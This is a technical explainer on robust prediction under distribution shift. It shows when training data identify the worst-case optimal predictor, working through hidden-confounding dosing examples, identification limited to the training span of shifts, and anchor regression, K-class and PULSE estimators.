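# When training data cannot determine the worst-case optimal predictor: test shifts in unseen directions

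## Background on prediction under shift, worst-case risk and identification

Statistical prediction usually relies on future data coming from the same distribution as the training data. Research on distribution shift examines what happens when this assumption fails and which predictors still do well. One common approach is to specify a set of plausible test distributions and pick the predictor with the smallest worst-case error over that set. This requires knowing how each candidate would perform on distributions that nobody has sampled yet, which the training data can only sometimes determine.

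In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, for example, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) trained predictors of organ failure on some intensive care databases and tested them on others. Their data cover about 400,000 patients in nine databases from the United States, Europe and China. The databases differ in monitoring equipment, in how readily doctors prescribe certain drugs or order lab tests, in which patients they include and in which variables they record. For one of them, from a children's hospital in China, a model trained on fewer than 100 of the hospital's own patients predicted creatinine (a marker of kidney function) a day ahead as well as models trained on six of the other databases.

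Some relationships between variables are more stable across environments than others. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure. Their use is also correlated with higher mortality, because doctors give them to very ill patients. Londschien and colleagues expect the effect on blood pressure to stay stable between hospitals, while the correlation with mortality can change with treatment policy.

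### Environments, interventions and risk

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, laboratory condition or time period, that supplies data from its own distribution. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) distinguishes the environments in the data from the much larger class in which the predictor has to work. For example, the data may come from ten countries, while the predictor has to work in every country in the world.

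Any conclusion about the larger class requires an account of how its members can differ. A structural causal model provides one by giving each variable an assignment that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. An intervention changes one variable's assignment and leaves the others alone. For example, a hospital may rewrite its dosing rules while patients' bodies respond to a given dose as before. This assumes that the other mechanisms stay the same, which Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, calls autonomy.

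A simple linear version comes from Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*:

X = A + η,  Y = β∗ᵀX + ξ.

Here X is the vector of inputs and Y is the outcome. The shift A is a random vector that is independent of the noise terms η and ξ, and its distribution varies between environments. The coefficients β∗ and the joint distribution of the noise are the same in every environment. Nonlinear models replace β∗ᵀX with a function f(X). In both cases, the part of the mechanism for Y that depends on the inputs is the causal function.

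The sources use the letter A differently. Here it means only the shift, as in Kostin and colleagues. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) and *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) use A for an observed exogenous variable that moves the inputs, such as a label for the hospital. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) calls this variable Z, which is the better choice. In its model, the inputs are a fixed matrix times Z plus noise, so the shift A is that matrix times Z. Some authors call Z an instrument, which can affect Y only through the inputs, while others call it an anchor, which may also affect Y directly.

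The squared-error risk of a predictor g in an environment is the expected value of (Y − g(X))² there. Its robust risk is its largest risk over all test distributions that a stated set of shifts allows. The worst-case optimal predictor, or minimax predictor, is the one with the smallest robust risk.

### Hidden confounding with one input

In a hypothetical hospital, let X be the dose of a drug and Y a marker of illness the next day, both as deviations from their averages. Each extra unit of the drug lowers the marker by half a unit, so β∗ = −0.5. The severity of a patient's illness, H, is not recorded. It raises the dose, because doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and it also raises the marker directly. The input noise is η = H + N₁ and the outcome noise is ξ = 2H + N₂, where H, N₁ and N₂ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. Hidden confounding is this dependence between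 the two noise terms, caused by an unobserved variable.

In the training hospital A = 0. Regressing Y on X gives the slope

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = β∗ + Cov(η, ξ) / Var(η) = −0.5 + 2/2 = 0.5.

Higher doses are associated with worse outcomes even though the drug helps. A slope of 0.5 is still right for prediction within this hospital, because a high dose indicates that the patient is very ill. Its risk is 3, compared with 5 for the causal slope of −0.5, which does not use this information.

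Now suppose another hospital adds to each dose an amount A that has nothing to do with severity, and write m for the expected value of A². A predictor with slope b then has the risk

(b − β∗)²(2 + m) − 4(b − β∗) + 5.

With the causal slope, the risk is 5 for every m. With the regression slope, it is 3 + m, which exceeds 5 when m is greater than 2. Minimizing the risk over b gives b = −0.5 + 2/(2 + m), which is the worst-case optimal slope when m is the largest shift allowed.

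| Largest m allowed | Robust risk of regression slope 0.5 | Robust risk of causal slope −0.5 | Worst-case optimal slope | Its robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 18 | 21 | 5 | −0.4 | 4.8 |
| no limit | infinite | 5 | −0.5 | 5 |

The shift changes the distribution of Y given X as well as the distribution of doses. If A has mean zero and variance 18 in the new hospital, a fresh regression there would give a slope of −0.4 instead of 0.5. Gnecco and colleagues and Kostin and colleagues both stress that, under hidden confounding, a shift that acts directly only on the inputs can also alter this conditional distribution. Much of the older literature covers only covariate shift, where the conditional distribution stays fixed.

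### Why the optimum depends on the set of shifts

The bottom row of the table holds quite generally. Bühlmann describes the causal parameter as the minimizer of worst-case risk over perturbations that may be arbitrarily strong. A common reference for the result is *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015). Its theorem concerns predictors that use only a set of inputs for which the distribution of Y given those inputs never changes. The direct causes of Y are such a set when there is no hidden confounding. Christiansen and colleagues allow hidden confounding and prove that in linear models the causal function is the unique worst-case optimal predictor if the shifts create unbounded variability in every direction of the inputs. This is because the size of the shift multiplies any error in the slope in the formula for the risk.

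The kind of intervention matters as well as its strength. A hospital that assigns doses at random, for example, cuts the link between dose and severity. Christiansen and colleagues show that if the set of possible interventions includes one of this kind, the causal function is worst-case optimal, however mild the rest are. The causal function's error is ξ in every environment, so its risk is always the variance of ξ. In the randomized hospital, X carries no information about ξ, so no predictor can have a lower risk there.

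If the set contains only moderate shifts that leave the confounding in place, the causal function gives up accuracy to protect against shifts outside the set. Rothenhäusler and colleagues think this is the usual situation, because real perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large. Some empirical support comes from the experiments in *When Shift Happens* (2025), which suggest that hidden confounding is common in real tabular benchmarks and that adding informative non-causal inputs improves generalization on them. One would expect this improvement from the upper rows of the table if the shifts in these benchmarks are fairly small.

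Non-causal inputs can help even when every shift may be large. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, note that a predictor built on the direct causes of Y has constant risk under interventions on the inputs, provided the noise in Y is additive and independent of those causes. They then prove that a predictor that also uses certain effects of Y, which the interventions cannot reach, can do at least as well.

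A predictor that departs from the causal function can do worse than it if the set of shifts is wrongly specified. In the invented hospital, a slope of 0 is optimal when m is at most 2, but at m = 18 that slope has a risk of 8, while the causal slope has a risk of 5. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, in general, a worst-case optimal predictor has a robust risk no larger than the causal function's over any subset of the interventions the predictor was built for, but can do worse outside that set.

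### Identification

These calculations used β∗ and the covariance of the noise, which do not appear in any hospital's records. Suppose the variables are Gaussian and only the training hospital supplies data. Then we can learn from the data that X has variance 2, Y has variance 3.5 and their covariance is 1. The confounded model above produces these numbers, but so does a model without confounding in which β∗ = 0.5 and ξ has variance 3 and is independent of η. Jakobsen also gives a pair of this type. Different causal models with the same training distributions are called observationally equivalent.

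With shifts up to m = 18, the best predictor has slope −0.4 if the confounded model is true and 0.5 if the unconfounded model is true. Using 0.5 in the confounded model gives a robust risk of 21, compared with 4.8 for the best slope. Using −0.4 in the unconfounded model gives 19.2, compared with 3 for the best slope.

Christiansen and colleagues turn this into a definition. Fix a class of causal models, a class of prediction functions and a set of interventions, and let R(g; M) be the robust risk of g when M is the true model. The training distribution and the model class admit distribution generalization if for every ε > 0 there is a single function g such that

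R(g; M′) ≤ inf R(h; M′) + ε

for every model M′ in the class that yields the same training distribution. The infimum runs over all prediction functions h. What makes the condition demanding is the order of the choices, since one has to settle on g before knowing which M′ is true. In the example with m up to 18 the condition fails. A slope of 0.05 misses the optimum by 4.05 in both models, and any other slope misses by more in one of them.

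The definition does not require finding the causal function. With m = 0, the slope 0.5 is optimal in both models, so generalization is possible although the effect of the drug remains unknown. The training distributions can thus identify the worst-case optimal predictor, meaning that they determine it uniquely, without identifying β∗. Gnecco and colleagues also use the term "distribution generalization", but for a weaker property, which requires only that some function attain the smallest worst-case risk and that this risk be finite. The data need not determine that function.

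A second training hospital would help distinguish the two models. If its doses are one unit higher on average for reasons unrelated to severity, its average marker will be half a unit lower under the confounded model and half a unit higher under the unconfounded one. When there are many inputs, the training environments may shift only some of them. The training span S is the linear subspace of input directions in which the training environments differ in mean or variance, and an unseen direction is a direction of test shift orthogonal to S. In linear models with hidden confounding, identification requires the test shifts to stay within S. In flexible nonlinear models, it requires the test inputs to stay within the support of the training inputs, the region where the training distributions place probability. Where identification fails, Kostin and colleagues propose judging a predictor by its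 worst-case robust risk, the largest robust risk over all models observationally equivalent to the true one.

Some assumption about the test environment is unavoidable. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that one can use training data to test whether a relationship is the same in all the training environments, but not whether it will also hold in the test environment. They doubt that any nontrivial guarantee is possible without such an assumption.

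### Identification and estimation

Identification analysis assumes the training distributions are known exactly, as if the sample were infinite. Estimation error is a separate problem that arises because the number of patients is finite. More records from the same hospital reduce estimation error but don't help distinguish the two models above. Even a small sample from a hospital with a different dosing policy can distinguish them, though the resulting estimate may be rough.

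A quantity can be hard to estimate even when the data identify it. Two-stage least squares, a standard method for instruments, regresses the inputs on the instruments, then the outcome on the fitted inputs. With valid instruments that move every input direction, it recovers the causal coefficients in the limit of infinite data. But Jakobsen notes that when there are exactly as many instruments as inputs, the estimator has no moments of any order, so even its mean does not exist. An alternative he developed with Jonas Peters has less variance but some bias towards ordinary regression. In their simulations, it had the smaller mean squared error roughly where the instruments were weak and the confounding was mild.

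## Linear models: the predictor is fixed only within the span of the training shifts

For linear models, the requirement that test shifts stay within the training span S follows from Kostin and colleagues' first proposition. The proof of that proposition uses only means and second moments.

### The model and the allowed shifts

The model is still X = A + η and Y = β∗ᵀX + ξ, but X, A and η now have d components each. Both noise terms have mean zero. Every environment shares β∗, the covariance matrix Σ_η of the input noise, the vector Σ_ηξ of covariances between the input noise and the outcome noise, and the variance σ² of the outcome noise. Hidden confounding makes Σ_ηξ nonzero. One training environment, the reference environment, has no shift, so A = 0 there.

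The equation X = A + η can hold even when some inputs are effects of Y. Suppose one input is a symptom that equals Y plus its own noise. The noise in Y is then part of the noise in the symptom, so η and ξ are correlated, just as they would be under confounding. Kostin and colleagues show that any linear structural causal model without feedback loops has this form, provided that the interventions add shifts to the inputs only.

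The model excludes shifts that act directly on Y or on a hidden confounder. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) simulates two environments, the second of which shifts Y as well as both inputs. If only the inputs had shifted, comparing second moments between the environments would recover β∗. Because Y also shifted, the comparison gives coefficients of 0.44 and −0.92 instead of the causal coefficients, 1 and 0.

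The predictor's user has to specify how large the test shift may be and in which directions. Kostin and colleagues represent this choice with a positive semidefinite matrix M and allow every shift A with E[AAᵀ] ≼ M, which means that E[(vᵀA)²] is at most vᵀMv for every direction v. Since E[AAᵀ] is the covariance of A plus its mean times the transpose of its mean, the bound covers changes in both the average inputs and their spread. Test shifts can occur only in directions within the range of M, the set of all vectors Mv. The user chooses M from what they know about the test environment. If they know nothing, they have to choose an M that is large in every direction.

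### The worst-case optimal predictor

A linear predictor with coefficients b makes the error

Y − bᵀX = (β∗ − b)ᵀ(A + η) + ξ.

The shift is independent of the noise, and the noise has mean zero, so the cross terms between A and the noise vanish when we square this and take the expectation. The risk is

(β∗ − b)ᵀ(E[AAᵀ] + Σ_η)(β∗ − b) + 2(β∗ − b)ᵀΣ_ηξ + σ².

The shift appears only in the first term, which grows with E[AAᵀ]. The worst allowed shift therefore has E[AAᵀ] = M, and a Gaussian shift with mean zero and covariance M attains this. Replacing E[AAᵀ] by M gives the robust risk. It is a quadratic function of b, and setting its gradient to zero gives the worst-case optimal predictor, which Kostin and colleagues call the robust predictor:

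b_M = β∗ + (M + Σ_η)⁻¹Σ_ηξ.

In the one-drug hospital example, Σ_η and Σ_ηξ were both 2, so the formula reduces to the earlier slope of −0.5 + 2/(2 + m). Again, the predictor ranges from ordinary regression at M = 0 to the causal coefficients as M grows without limit in every direction. If M grows only in some directions, the predictor stops using the confounding along those directions but keeps using it along the others.

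The robust risk of any other predictor b exceeds the minimum by (b − b_M)ᵀ(M + Σ_η)(b − b_M), so an error in the coefficients raises the robust risk more along directions in which M is large.

### Models that fit the same training data

The formula for b_M contains β∗ and Σ_ηξ, and neither is directly observable. To find out how much the training distributions reveal about them, write Q for the matrix E[AAᵀ] in a given training environment. The second moments there are

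E[XXᵀ] = Σ_η + Q,  E[XY] = (Σ_η + Q)β∗ + Σ_ηξ.

In the reference environment Q = 0, so its inputs determine Σ_η. Subtracting the reference moments from those of another environment leaves Q and Qβ∗, because the unknown Σ_ηξ is the same in both and cancels. Q and Qβ∗ determine only the component of β∗ in the range of Q. From all the training environments together, we learn only the component of β∗ in the training span S, the range of the sum of the matrices Q.

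Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017) had already built an estimator on this subtraction in *Causal Dantzig*. They observed that confounding makes E[X(Y − β∗ᵀX)] nonzero but leaves it equal across environments, a property they called inner-product invariance. In their example, only the second of three inputs affects Y, and the first is partly an effect of Y. The second environment raises the noise variance of all three inputs from 1 to 4 and leaves the means unchanged. With 1,000 samples from each environment, the estimated coefficients were −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03, against true values of 0, 1 and 0.

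Two environments were enough there because a change in variance can cover many directions at once, whereas a change in the mean covers only one. If environments differ only in their means, S gains at most one dimension with each new environment, so recovering all of β∗ requires at least d environments besides the reference. Kostin and colleagues cite a requirement of this order for robustness to arbitrary shifts. One of their simulations has 15 inputs and six randomly chosen mean shifts, which leaves β∗ undetermined in nine dimensions.

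It remains to check that the training data reveal nothing about β∗ outside S. Take any vector α orthogonal to S. In every training environment E[(αᵀA)²] = αᵀQα = 0, so αᵀA is zero with probability one, and αᵀX equals αᵀη. We can therefore add αᵀX to the causal part of the equation for Y and subtract αᵀη from the noise:

Y = β∗ᵀX + ξ = (β∗ + α)ᵀX + (ξ − αᵀη).

The right-hand side is another model of the same kind. It has

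- causal coefficients β∗ + α,
- confounding Σ_ηξ − Σ_ηα,
- outcome noise variance σ² − 2αᵀΣ_ηξ + αᵀΣ_ηα,

and the same input noise as before. Kostin and colleagues arrive at this set by matching first and second moments, environment by environment. Rewriting the equation shows slightly more. Since X and Y are the same random variables in both models, their whole distributions agree, whatever the shape of the noise. Skewed or heavy-tailed noise therefore cannot help to identify β∗, unless one also restricts how η and ξ may depend on each other.

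One member of the set is easy to compute. The training data determine β^S, the projection of β∗ onto S. Choosing α to remove the rest of β∗ gives an equivalent model with causal coefficients β^S and confounding term E[XY] − Σ_ηβ^S, where E[XY] is taken in the reference environment. We have no reason to believe this model is the true one, but every other model in the set differs from it by some α.

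### When the models agree on the predictor

Replacing β∗ by β∗ + α and Σ_ηξ by Σ_ηξ − Σ_ηα in the formula for the worst-case optimal predictor gives

β∗ + α + (M + Σ_η)⁻¹(Σ_ηξ − Σ_ηα) = b_M + (M + Σ_η)⁻¹Mα.

The equality follows from writing α as (M + Σ_η)⁻¹(M + Σ_η)α and cancelling the two terms with Σ_ηα. Switching from one equivalent model to another therefore changes the optimal predictor by (M + Σ_η)⁻¹Mα. Since M + Σ_η is invertible, the predictor is unchanged only if Mα = 0.

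If every α orthogonal to S is possible, identification requires Mα = 0 for every such α. M is symmetric, so the vectors it sends to zero are exactly those orthogonal to its range. The training distributions therefore identify the worst-case optimal predictor exactly when the range of M lies in S. Kostin and colleagues write M as a part with range in S plus a multiple of a projection onto directions orthogonal to S. In their notation, the condition is that the second part is zero. The derivation above doesn't require this decomposition.

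The condition is sufficient because of what happens in the test environment. If the test shifts stay in S, then αᵀA is zero there too, and the rewritten equation for Y holds in the test environment just as it did in training. The equivalent models disagree about β∗ but agree on every allowed test distribution, so they agree on the robust risk of every predictor as well as on which predictor is best. If the shifts leave S, the robust risk of b under the rewritten model differs from its robust risk under the original one by

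αᵀMα + 2αᵀM(β∗ − b).

The difference depends on b, which is why the models can rank the same two predictors in opposite orders.

None of this requires β∗ to be identified. If the range of M lies in S, inserting β^S and its matching confounding term into the formula for b_M gives the right answer, even if β^S is far from β∗. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen had already found a version of this gap between causal and predictive identification. Assuming an unshifted environment and no exact linear dependence among the shifts within an environment, they prove that the causal coefficients are identifiable if and only if each input receives a shift of its own in at least one environment. If some inputs never do, their estimating equation has many solutions. Each solution has the same error distribution in all the training environments and in any new environment that shifts only inputs already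 shifted in training, however strongly. This guarantees a stable error but not necessarily a small one. For test shifts of limited strength, b_M does at least as well and usually better.

Several methods for robust prediction satisfy the condition by construction. Anchor regression, for example, protects only against shifts in the directions that its exogenous variable moves the data. Kostin and colleagues note that earlier work either considered only such cases or went no further when identification failed.

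The word "exactly" is justified only if every α is allowed. Further assumptions, such as that few inputs have a causal effect, can rule out some values of α, and in favourable cases they leave only α = 0. A bound on the size of β∗ alone limits how far the predictor can vary but generally doesn't determine it.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Consider a hypothetical study of two drugs. The training hospitals dose drug 1 differently but follow the same rules for drug 2. Σ_η is the identity matrix, and the only training shift is along input 1, so S contains the multiples of (1, 0). There are two possibilities:

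- In the causal world, each drug raises the marker of illness by one unit per unit of dose, so β∗ = (1, 1). Only the dose of drug 1 is confounded, with Σ_ηξ = (0.5, 0), and the noise variance σ² is 1.
- In the confounded world, drug 2 has no effect, so β∗ = (1, 0), but sicker patients receive more of it. Here Σ_ηξ = (0.5, 1) and σ² = 2.

The confounded world is the causal world with α = (0, −1). In the reference hospital, both worlds give E[XY] = (1.5, 1) and E[Y²] = 4. If the other training hospital adds a shift with mean zero and variance 4 to the dose of drug 1, both worlds give E[XY] = (5.5, 1) and E[Y²] = 8 there. If the noise and the shift are Gaussian, these numbers and the second moments of the inputs determine the distributions, so the two worlds produce identical training data.

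Comparing the hospitals reveals the effect of drug 1. The variance of its dose and the covariance of that dose with the marker both rise by 4, so one unit of drug 1 raises the marker by one unit. We have no such comparison for drug 2. We know only that its dose has a covariance of 1 with the marker, which could come from an effect of the drug, confounding, or both.

If the test hospital again changes only the dosing of drug 1, the ambiguity is harmless. For a shift of second moment 9 along input 1, both worlds have the same worst-case optimal predictor, (1.05, 1), with the same robust risk, 0.975. The coefficient of 1 on drug 2 represents the drug's effect in the causal world and the severity of the illness in the confounded world. The prediction is equally good in both worlds as long as the hospital follows the old rules for drug 2.

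If the test hospital instead changes the dosing of drug 2, with a shift of second moment 9 along input 2, the best predictor in the causal world is (1.5, 1). In the confounded world, the dose of drug 2 is no longer a reliable sign of severity, and the best predictor is (1.5, 0.1).

| Predictor | Robust risk in the causal world | Robust risk in the confounded world |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1) | 0.75 | 9.75 |
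| (1.5, 0.1) | 8.85 | 1.65 |

Using the predictor that is optimal for the other world raises the worst-case risk by 8.1 in both worlds. The two predictors differ by (0, −0.9), which matches the formula (M + Σ_η)⁻¹Mα with α = (0, −1).

The ambiguity can also spread to inputs whose effect is known. Suppose the test hospital adds the same random amount, with second moment 4.5, to the doses of both drugs. The direction (1, 1) is neither in S nor orthogonal to it. The best predictors are (1.275, 0.775) in the causal world and (0.825, 0.325) in the confounded world, so the right coefficient on drug 1 is now uncertain too. This happens because the two doses move together, so a predictor can use its coefficient on one drug to offset an error caused by the other. The training data therefore determine the best predictor only if the whole range of M lies in S, and shifting some of the inputs that will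 shift at test time does not guarantee this.

### Training data without an unshifted environment

An unshifted environment simplifies the algebra but is often unrealistic, because every hospital has its own dosing policy. Kostin and colleagues instead choose any one of the training environments as the reference and treat its variation as part of the noise. The covariance of X in that environment replaces Σ_η, and S contains only the directions in which the training environments differ from one another in mean or covariance. M limits the additional shift from the reference to the test environment, and the predictor is again identified when the range of M lies in S.

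The choice of reference affects which test environments this covers, since each must be a shifted version of the reference. Kostin and colleagues suggest choosing the environment with the smallest covariance. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) similarly assumes a reference environment with the smallest second moments, and shows how to relax this assumption. That reference environment may itself contain interventions.

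A shift that all training environments share does not enlarge S. Suppose every hospital in the example had randomized part of the dose of drug 2, with the same variance everywhere. This would be a proper experiment on drug 2, but an analyst who sees only the total dose could not separate the random part from the rest of the variation. If the hospitals had recorded the random part, it would be an observed exogenous variable, and the analyst could work out the effect of drug 2 from a single hospital's data.

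Differences between two shifted environments also need more care than differences from an unshifted one. An unshifted environment has the smallest second moment in every direction, so the matrices Q are all positive semidefinite and cannot cancel when added up. Without an unshifted environment, some differences may be positive and others negative, so they can cancel. Even within a single environment, a change in mean can offset a change in variance. For example, a dose with mean 0 and variance 2 has the same second moment as a dose with mean 1 and variance 1. One should therefore count differences in means and in covariances separately when working out S. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen describe the corresponding failures for a single input. The usual instrumental-variable estimator uses means and fails if only the variance changes, while their estimator uses second moments and fails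 if these happen to be equal.

Berarducci and colleagues build a predictor directly from such differences. They take two environments, neither of which has to be unshifted, and let D be the difference between their matrices E[XXᵀ]. Because D can have negative eigenvalues, they replace each eigenvalue by its absolute value to obtain a matrix |D|. They then minimize the average risk in the two environments plus a multiple of

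(b − β)ᵀ|D|(b − β),

where β is any vector for which Dβ equals the difference between the vectors E[XY]. If D is singular, there are infinitely many such β, provided there is one at all. They differ by vectors that D sends to zero. |D| sends the same vectors to zero, so the penalty is the same for every choice of β, and the predictor is unique as long as the inputs in at least one environment are not linearly dependent.

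Berarducci and colleagues get the same result with fewer assumptions. They do not assume a causal model, a linear relationship between X and Y, or even that the two environments have the same mechanism. Instead, they directly assume that the second moments of inputs and outcome in the test environment stay below the training average plus a multiple of the change seen in training. Kostin and colleagues can use their causal model to derive how Y responds to a new shift in the inputs. Berarducci and colleagues have no such model, so their assumption has to cover that response.

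### Why more samples do not help

In the two-drug example, the training sample has the same distribution in both worlds no matter how many patients the hospitals enrol, so no single estimator can approach (1.5, 1) in one world and (1.5, 0.1) in the other.

When the test shift has second moment 9 along input 2, the excess robust risk of any predictor, averaged over the two worlds, is at least 2.025. The predictor halfway between the two optima, (1.5, 0.55), attains this value. So for any estimator and any sample size, the expected excess risk is at least 2.025 in at least one of the worlds. When the training data identify the optimal predictor, the excess risk of a consistent estimator shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

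Cross-validation on the training hospitals doesn't help either. In the reference hospital, (1.5, 1) has a risk of 0.75 and (1.5, 0.1) a risk of 1.56, whichever world is real. In the other training hospital, the risks are 1.75 and 2.56. An analyst who compares the two predictors on held-out patients or a held-out hospital will therefore choose (1.5, 1), which is a serious mistake in the confounded world.

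Records of the test hospital's doses, without the outcomes, reveal the shift but not which world is real, because the distribution of X is the same in both worlds even after the shift. The second moment of the test inputs minus Σ_η equals E[AAᵀ] in the test hospital, and one can check whether its range lies in S. Kostin and colleagues suggest using the second moment of the test inputs itself as M. That is a valid upper bound, but without subtracting Σ_η it includes the ordinary noise in every direction, so its range is the whole space and the condition for identification fails unless S is the whole space too.

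As with one drug, a few outcomes observed under a new kind of shift can distinguish the causal world from the confounded one. Suppose a hospital raises the dose of drug 2 by three units for everyone. The average marker rises by 3 in the causal world and stays the same in the confounded world. The marker's standard deviation across patients is 2 in both worlds, so the average over 16 patients has a standard error of 0.5, and the two predicted averages are six standard errors apart.

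Sample size matters again when the new shift is weak. If the hospital raised the dose by only 0.1 units, input 2 would still belong to S, and in principle the data would identify the predictor for any test shift. But separating the two worlds equally well would require 14,400 patients instead of 16, even with the reference average known exactly. Finite samples also make S hard to estimate. Estimated covariance matrices almost always differ a little in every direction, even where the true ones are equal, so a naive estimate of S would be the whole space. Kostin and colleagues say that one can estimate S consistently if, for instance, one knows the rank of each shift or the true shifts stand out clearly enough that one can discard the small eigenvalues.

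## What anchor regression and its extensions guarantee

Training data determine the worst-case optimal predictor when the range of M, the bound on the test shifts, lies in the training span S. One way to meet this condition is to set M to the second moment of the training shifts multiplied by a number γ. The user chooses γ to set how strong the test shifts may be within the directions seen in training. Anchor regression and its extensions all do this, and differ mainly in which part of the training variation they multiply.

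### The objective and the theorem

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues designed anchor regression for training data that include an exogenous variable Z, the anchor. In the version that Bühlmann presents, the inputs X, the outcome Y and the hidden variables H satisfy a linear system,

(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + ε + LZ.

The matrix B contains the effects of these variables on one another, and L contains the effects of the anchor on them. The noise ε is independent of Z, and all variables have mean zero. The anchor may act directly on Y and H as well as on the inputs.

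For given coefficients b, let P_Z(Y − bᵀX) be the expected value of the residual given Z. This is the part of the residual that the anchor explains. Anchor regression chooses b to minimize

E[(Y − bᵀX − P_Z(Y − bᵀX))²] + γ E[(P_Z(Y − bᵀX))²].

If Z is a hospital label, the second term is large when predictions are systematically too high in some hospitals and too low in others.

Suppose a test environment replaces Z with a random vector δ that is uncorrelated with ε and satisfies E[δδᵀ] ≼ γE[ZZᵀ]. The theorem is that, for every b, the largest risk over all such environments equals the objective above. The b that minimizes the objective is therefore worst-case optimal for shifts of up to γ times the training variation.

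The proof begins by solving the linear system, which shows that the residual equals wᵀ(ε + LZ), where the vector w depends on b and B. The anchor explains the wᵀLZ part. In the test environment, wᵀLδ replaces wᵀLZ and wᵀε stays the same. The expected square of wᵀLδ is at most γE[(wᵀLZ)²], and δ = √γ Z attains this bound.

Both terms of the objective can be computed from the training distribution without knowing B, L or the causal coefficients. But the proof needs linearity, because scaling Z by √γ must scale its effect on the residual by the same factor. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) note in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* that, for shifts of limited strength, earlier methods of this type had guarantees only in linear settings.

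If Z acts only on the inputs, the shift A is a fixed matrix times Z, and the theorem covers the bound M = γE[AAᵀ]. Each value of Z acts as a separate environment, so the range of E[AAᵀ] is the training span S. Kostin and colleagues conclude that the data identify the predictor for every γ. If Z also acts on Y or H, the shifts that the predictor protects against may affect them too, but only in the combinations that Z produced in training.

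### From least squares to instrumental variables

At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary risk, so anchor regression is least squares. At γ = 0 it uses only the variation in X and Y that the anchor does not explain. As γ goes to infinity, the solution approaches the b with the smallest training risk among those that leave the residual uncorrelated with the anchor, E[Z(Y − bᵀX)] = 0. If the anchors are valid instruments that move every input direction, only β∗ satisfies this equation, and the limit is two-stage least squares.

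With fewer anchors than inputs, there are fewer equations than coefficients, so infinitely many b satisfy them. For each such b, the residual has the same distribution under every shift the anchor could produce, however strong. Anchor regression still has a unique solution at every positive γ, as long as the inputs are linearly independent.

The two-drug example shows what this solution looks like. Suppose that a single hospital randomizes part of the dose of drug 1 and records that part as Z, with variance 4. The noise terms are as before. In both the causal and the confounded world, anchor regression gives the coefficients

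(1 + 0.5/(1 + 4γ), 1).

The coefficients equal (1.1, 1) for least squares and tend to (1, 1) as γ grows. At γ = 2.25 they are (1.05, 1), matching the predictor found earlier for a shift of second moment 9 in the dose of drug 1. The coefficient on drug 2 is 1 at every γ, although that drug has no effect in the confounded world.

Increasing γ does not protect against shifts in a direction in which training never varied, because multiplying E[AAᵀ] by a larger number leaves the range of that matrix unchanged. Suppose that in the confounded world a test hospital stops randomizing drug 1 and adds a shift of second moment 9 to the dose of drug 2. The least-squares predictor then has a risk of 9.91, and raising γ to infinity increases the risk slightly, to 10.

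### Choosing γ

The training data do not show how strong the test shifts will be. Bühlmann suggests choosing γ from prior knowledge, or leaving out one or several environments at a time and picking the γ with the smallest worst-case error on the left-out environments. The second method assumes that future environments will differ from the training environments about as much as the training environments differ from one another.

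He also interprets γ using only the training distribution. If X, Y and Z are jointly Gaussian, the explained part of the residual is Gaussian. For a given value of Z, the expected squared error is the first term of the objective plus the square of the explained part. That square is E[(P_Z(Y − bᵀX))²] times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. The objective is therefore a quantile of the expected squared error across values of Z, and γ is the matching quantile of the chi-squared distribution. For example, γ = 7 is the 99.2% quantile, so the predictor minimizes the error level that only 0.8% of Z values exceed.

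### K-class estimators and PULSE

Economists had already used the same family of estimators for decades to estimate causal effects with instruments. These K-class estimators, which Theil introduced in 1958, minimize 1 − κ times the ordinary squared error plus κ times the part that the instruments explain, so κ = 0 gives least squares and κ = 1 gives two-stage least squares. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, show that for κ below 1 this is anchor regression with γ = 1/(1 − κ). At κ = 0.9, the estimator protects against shifts of up to ten times the training variation.

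A K-class estimator consistently estimates causal effects if κ tends to 1 as the sample grows. With κ fixed below 1, it generally remains biased, but the theorem shows that it is optimal for prediction under shifts of limited strength. Jakobsen and Peters extend this result to predictors that include some of the exogenous variables. They also show that the result still holds if the user wrongly assumes that an exogenous variable has no direct effect on Y, a mistake that would generally invalidate an estimate of the causal effect.

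Their theorem does not cover estimators that choose κ from the data, such as PULSE, the "p-uncorrelated least squares estimator", the lower-variance alternative to two-stage least squares mentioned in the background section. PULSE selects the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the training sample among all those for which a test does not reject zero correlation between Z and the residual. The test multiplies the sample size by the share of the squared residuals that Z explains and compares the result with a chi-squared quantile. The set of coefficients that pass the test need not be convex, which usually makes such a minimization hard. But Jakobsen and Peters prove that the solution is the K-class estimator closest to least squares that passes the test, so a binary search over κ finds it.

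The shifts that PULSE protects against therefore depend on the sample. With weak instruments or few observations, the test rejects few coefficient values, and PULSE stays close to least squares. As the sample grows, the test detects smaller correlations, so κ moves towards 1 and the protection gets stronger. A user worried about a particular test environment would want to set the strength of protection directly.

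PULSE also works with fewer instruments than inputs. Jakobsen and Peters note that minimizing the squared error subject to zero correlation can then be seen as choosing the least confounded of the causal models that fit the training distribution. In the two-drug example, this means choosing the causal world, even though the data fit the confounded world equally well.

### Changes in variance

In the original version of the two-drug example, the training hospitals differed only in the variance of the drug 1 dose, and nobody recorded the random part of the dose. A hospital label explains none of the residual, because the average residual is the same in both hospitals. Anchor regression with this label as its anchor therefore reduces to least squares on the pooled data at every γ, even though drug 1 lies in the training span.

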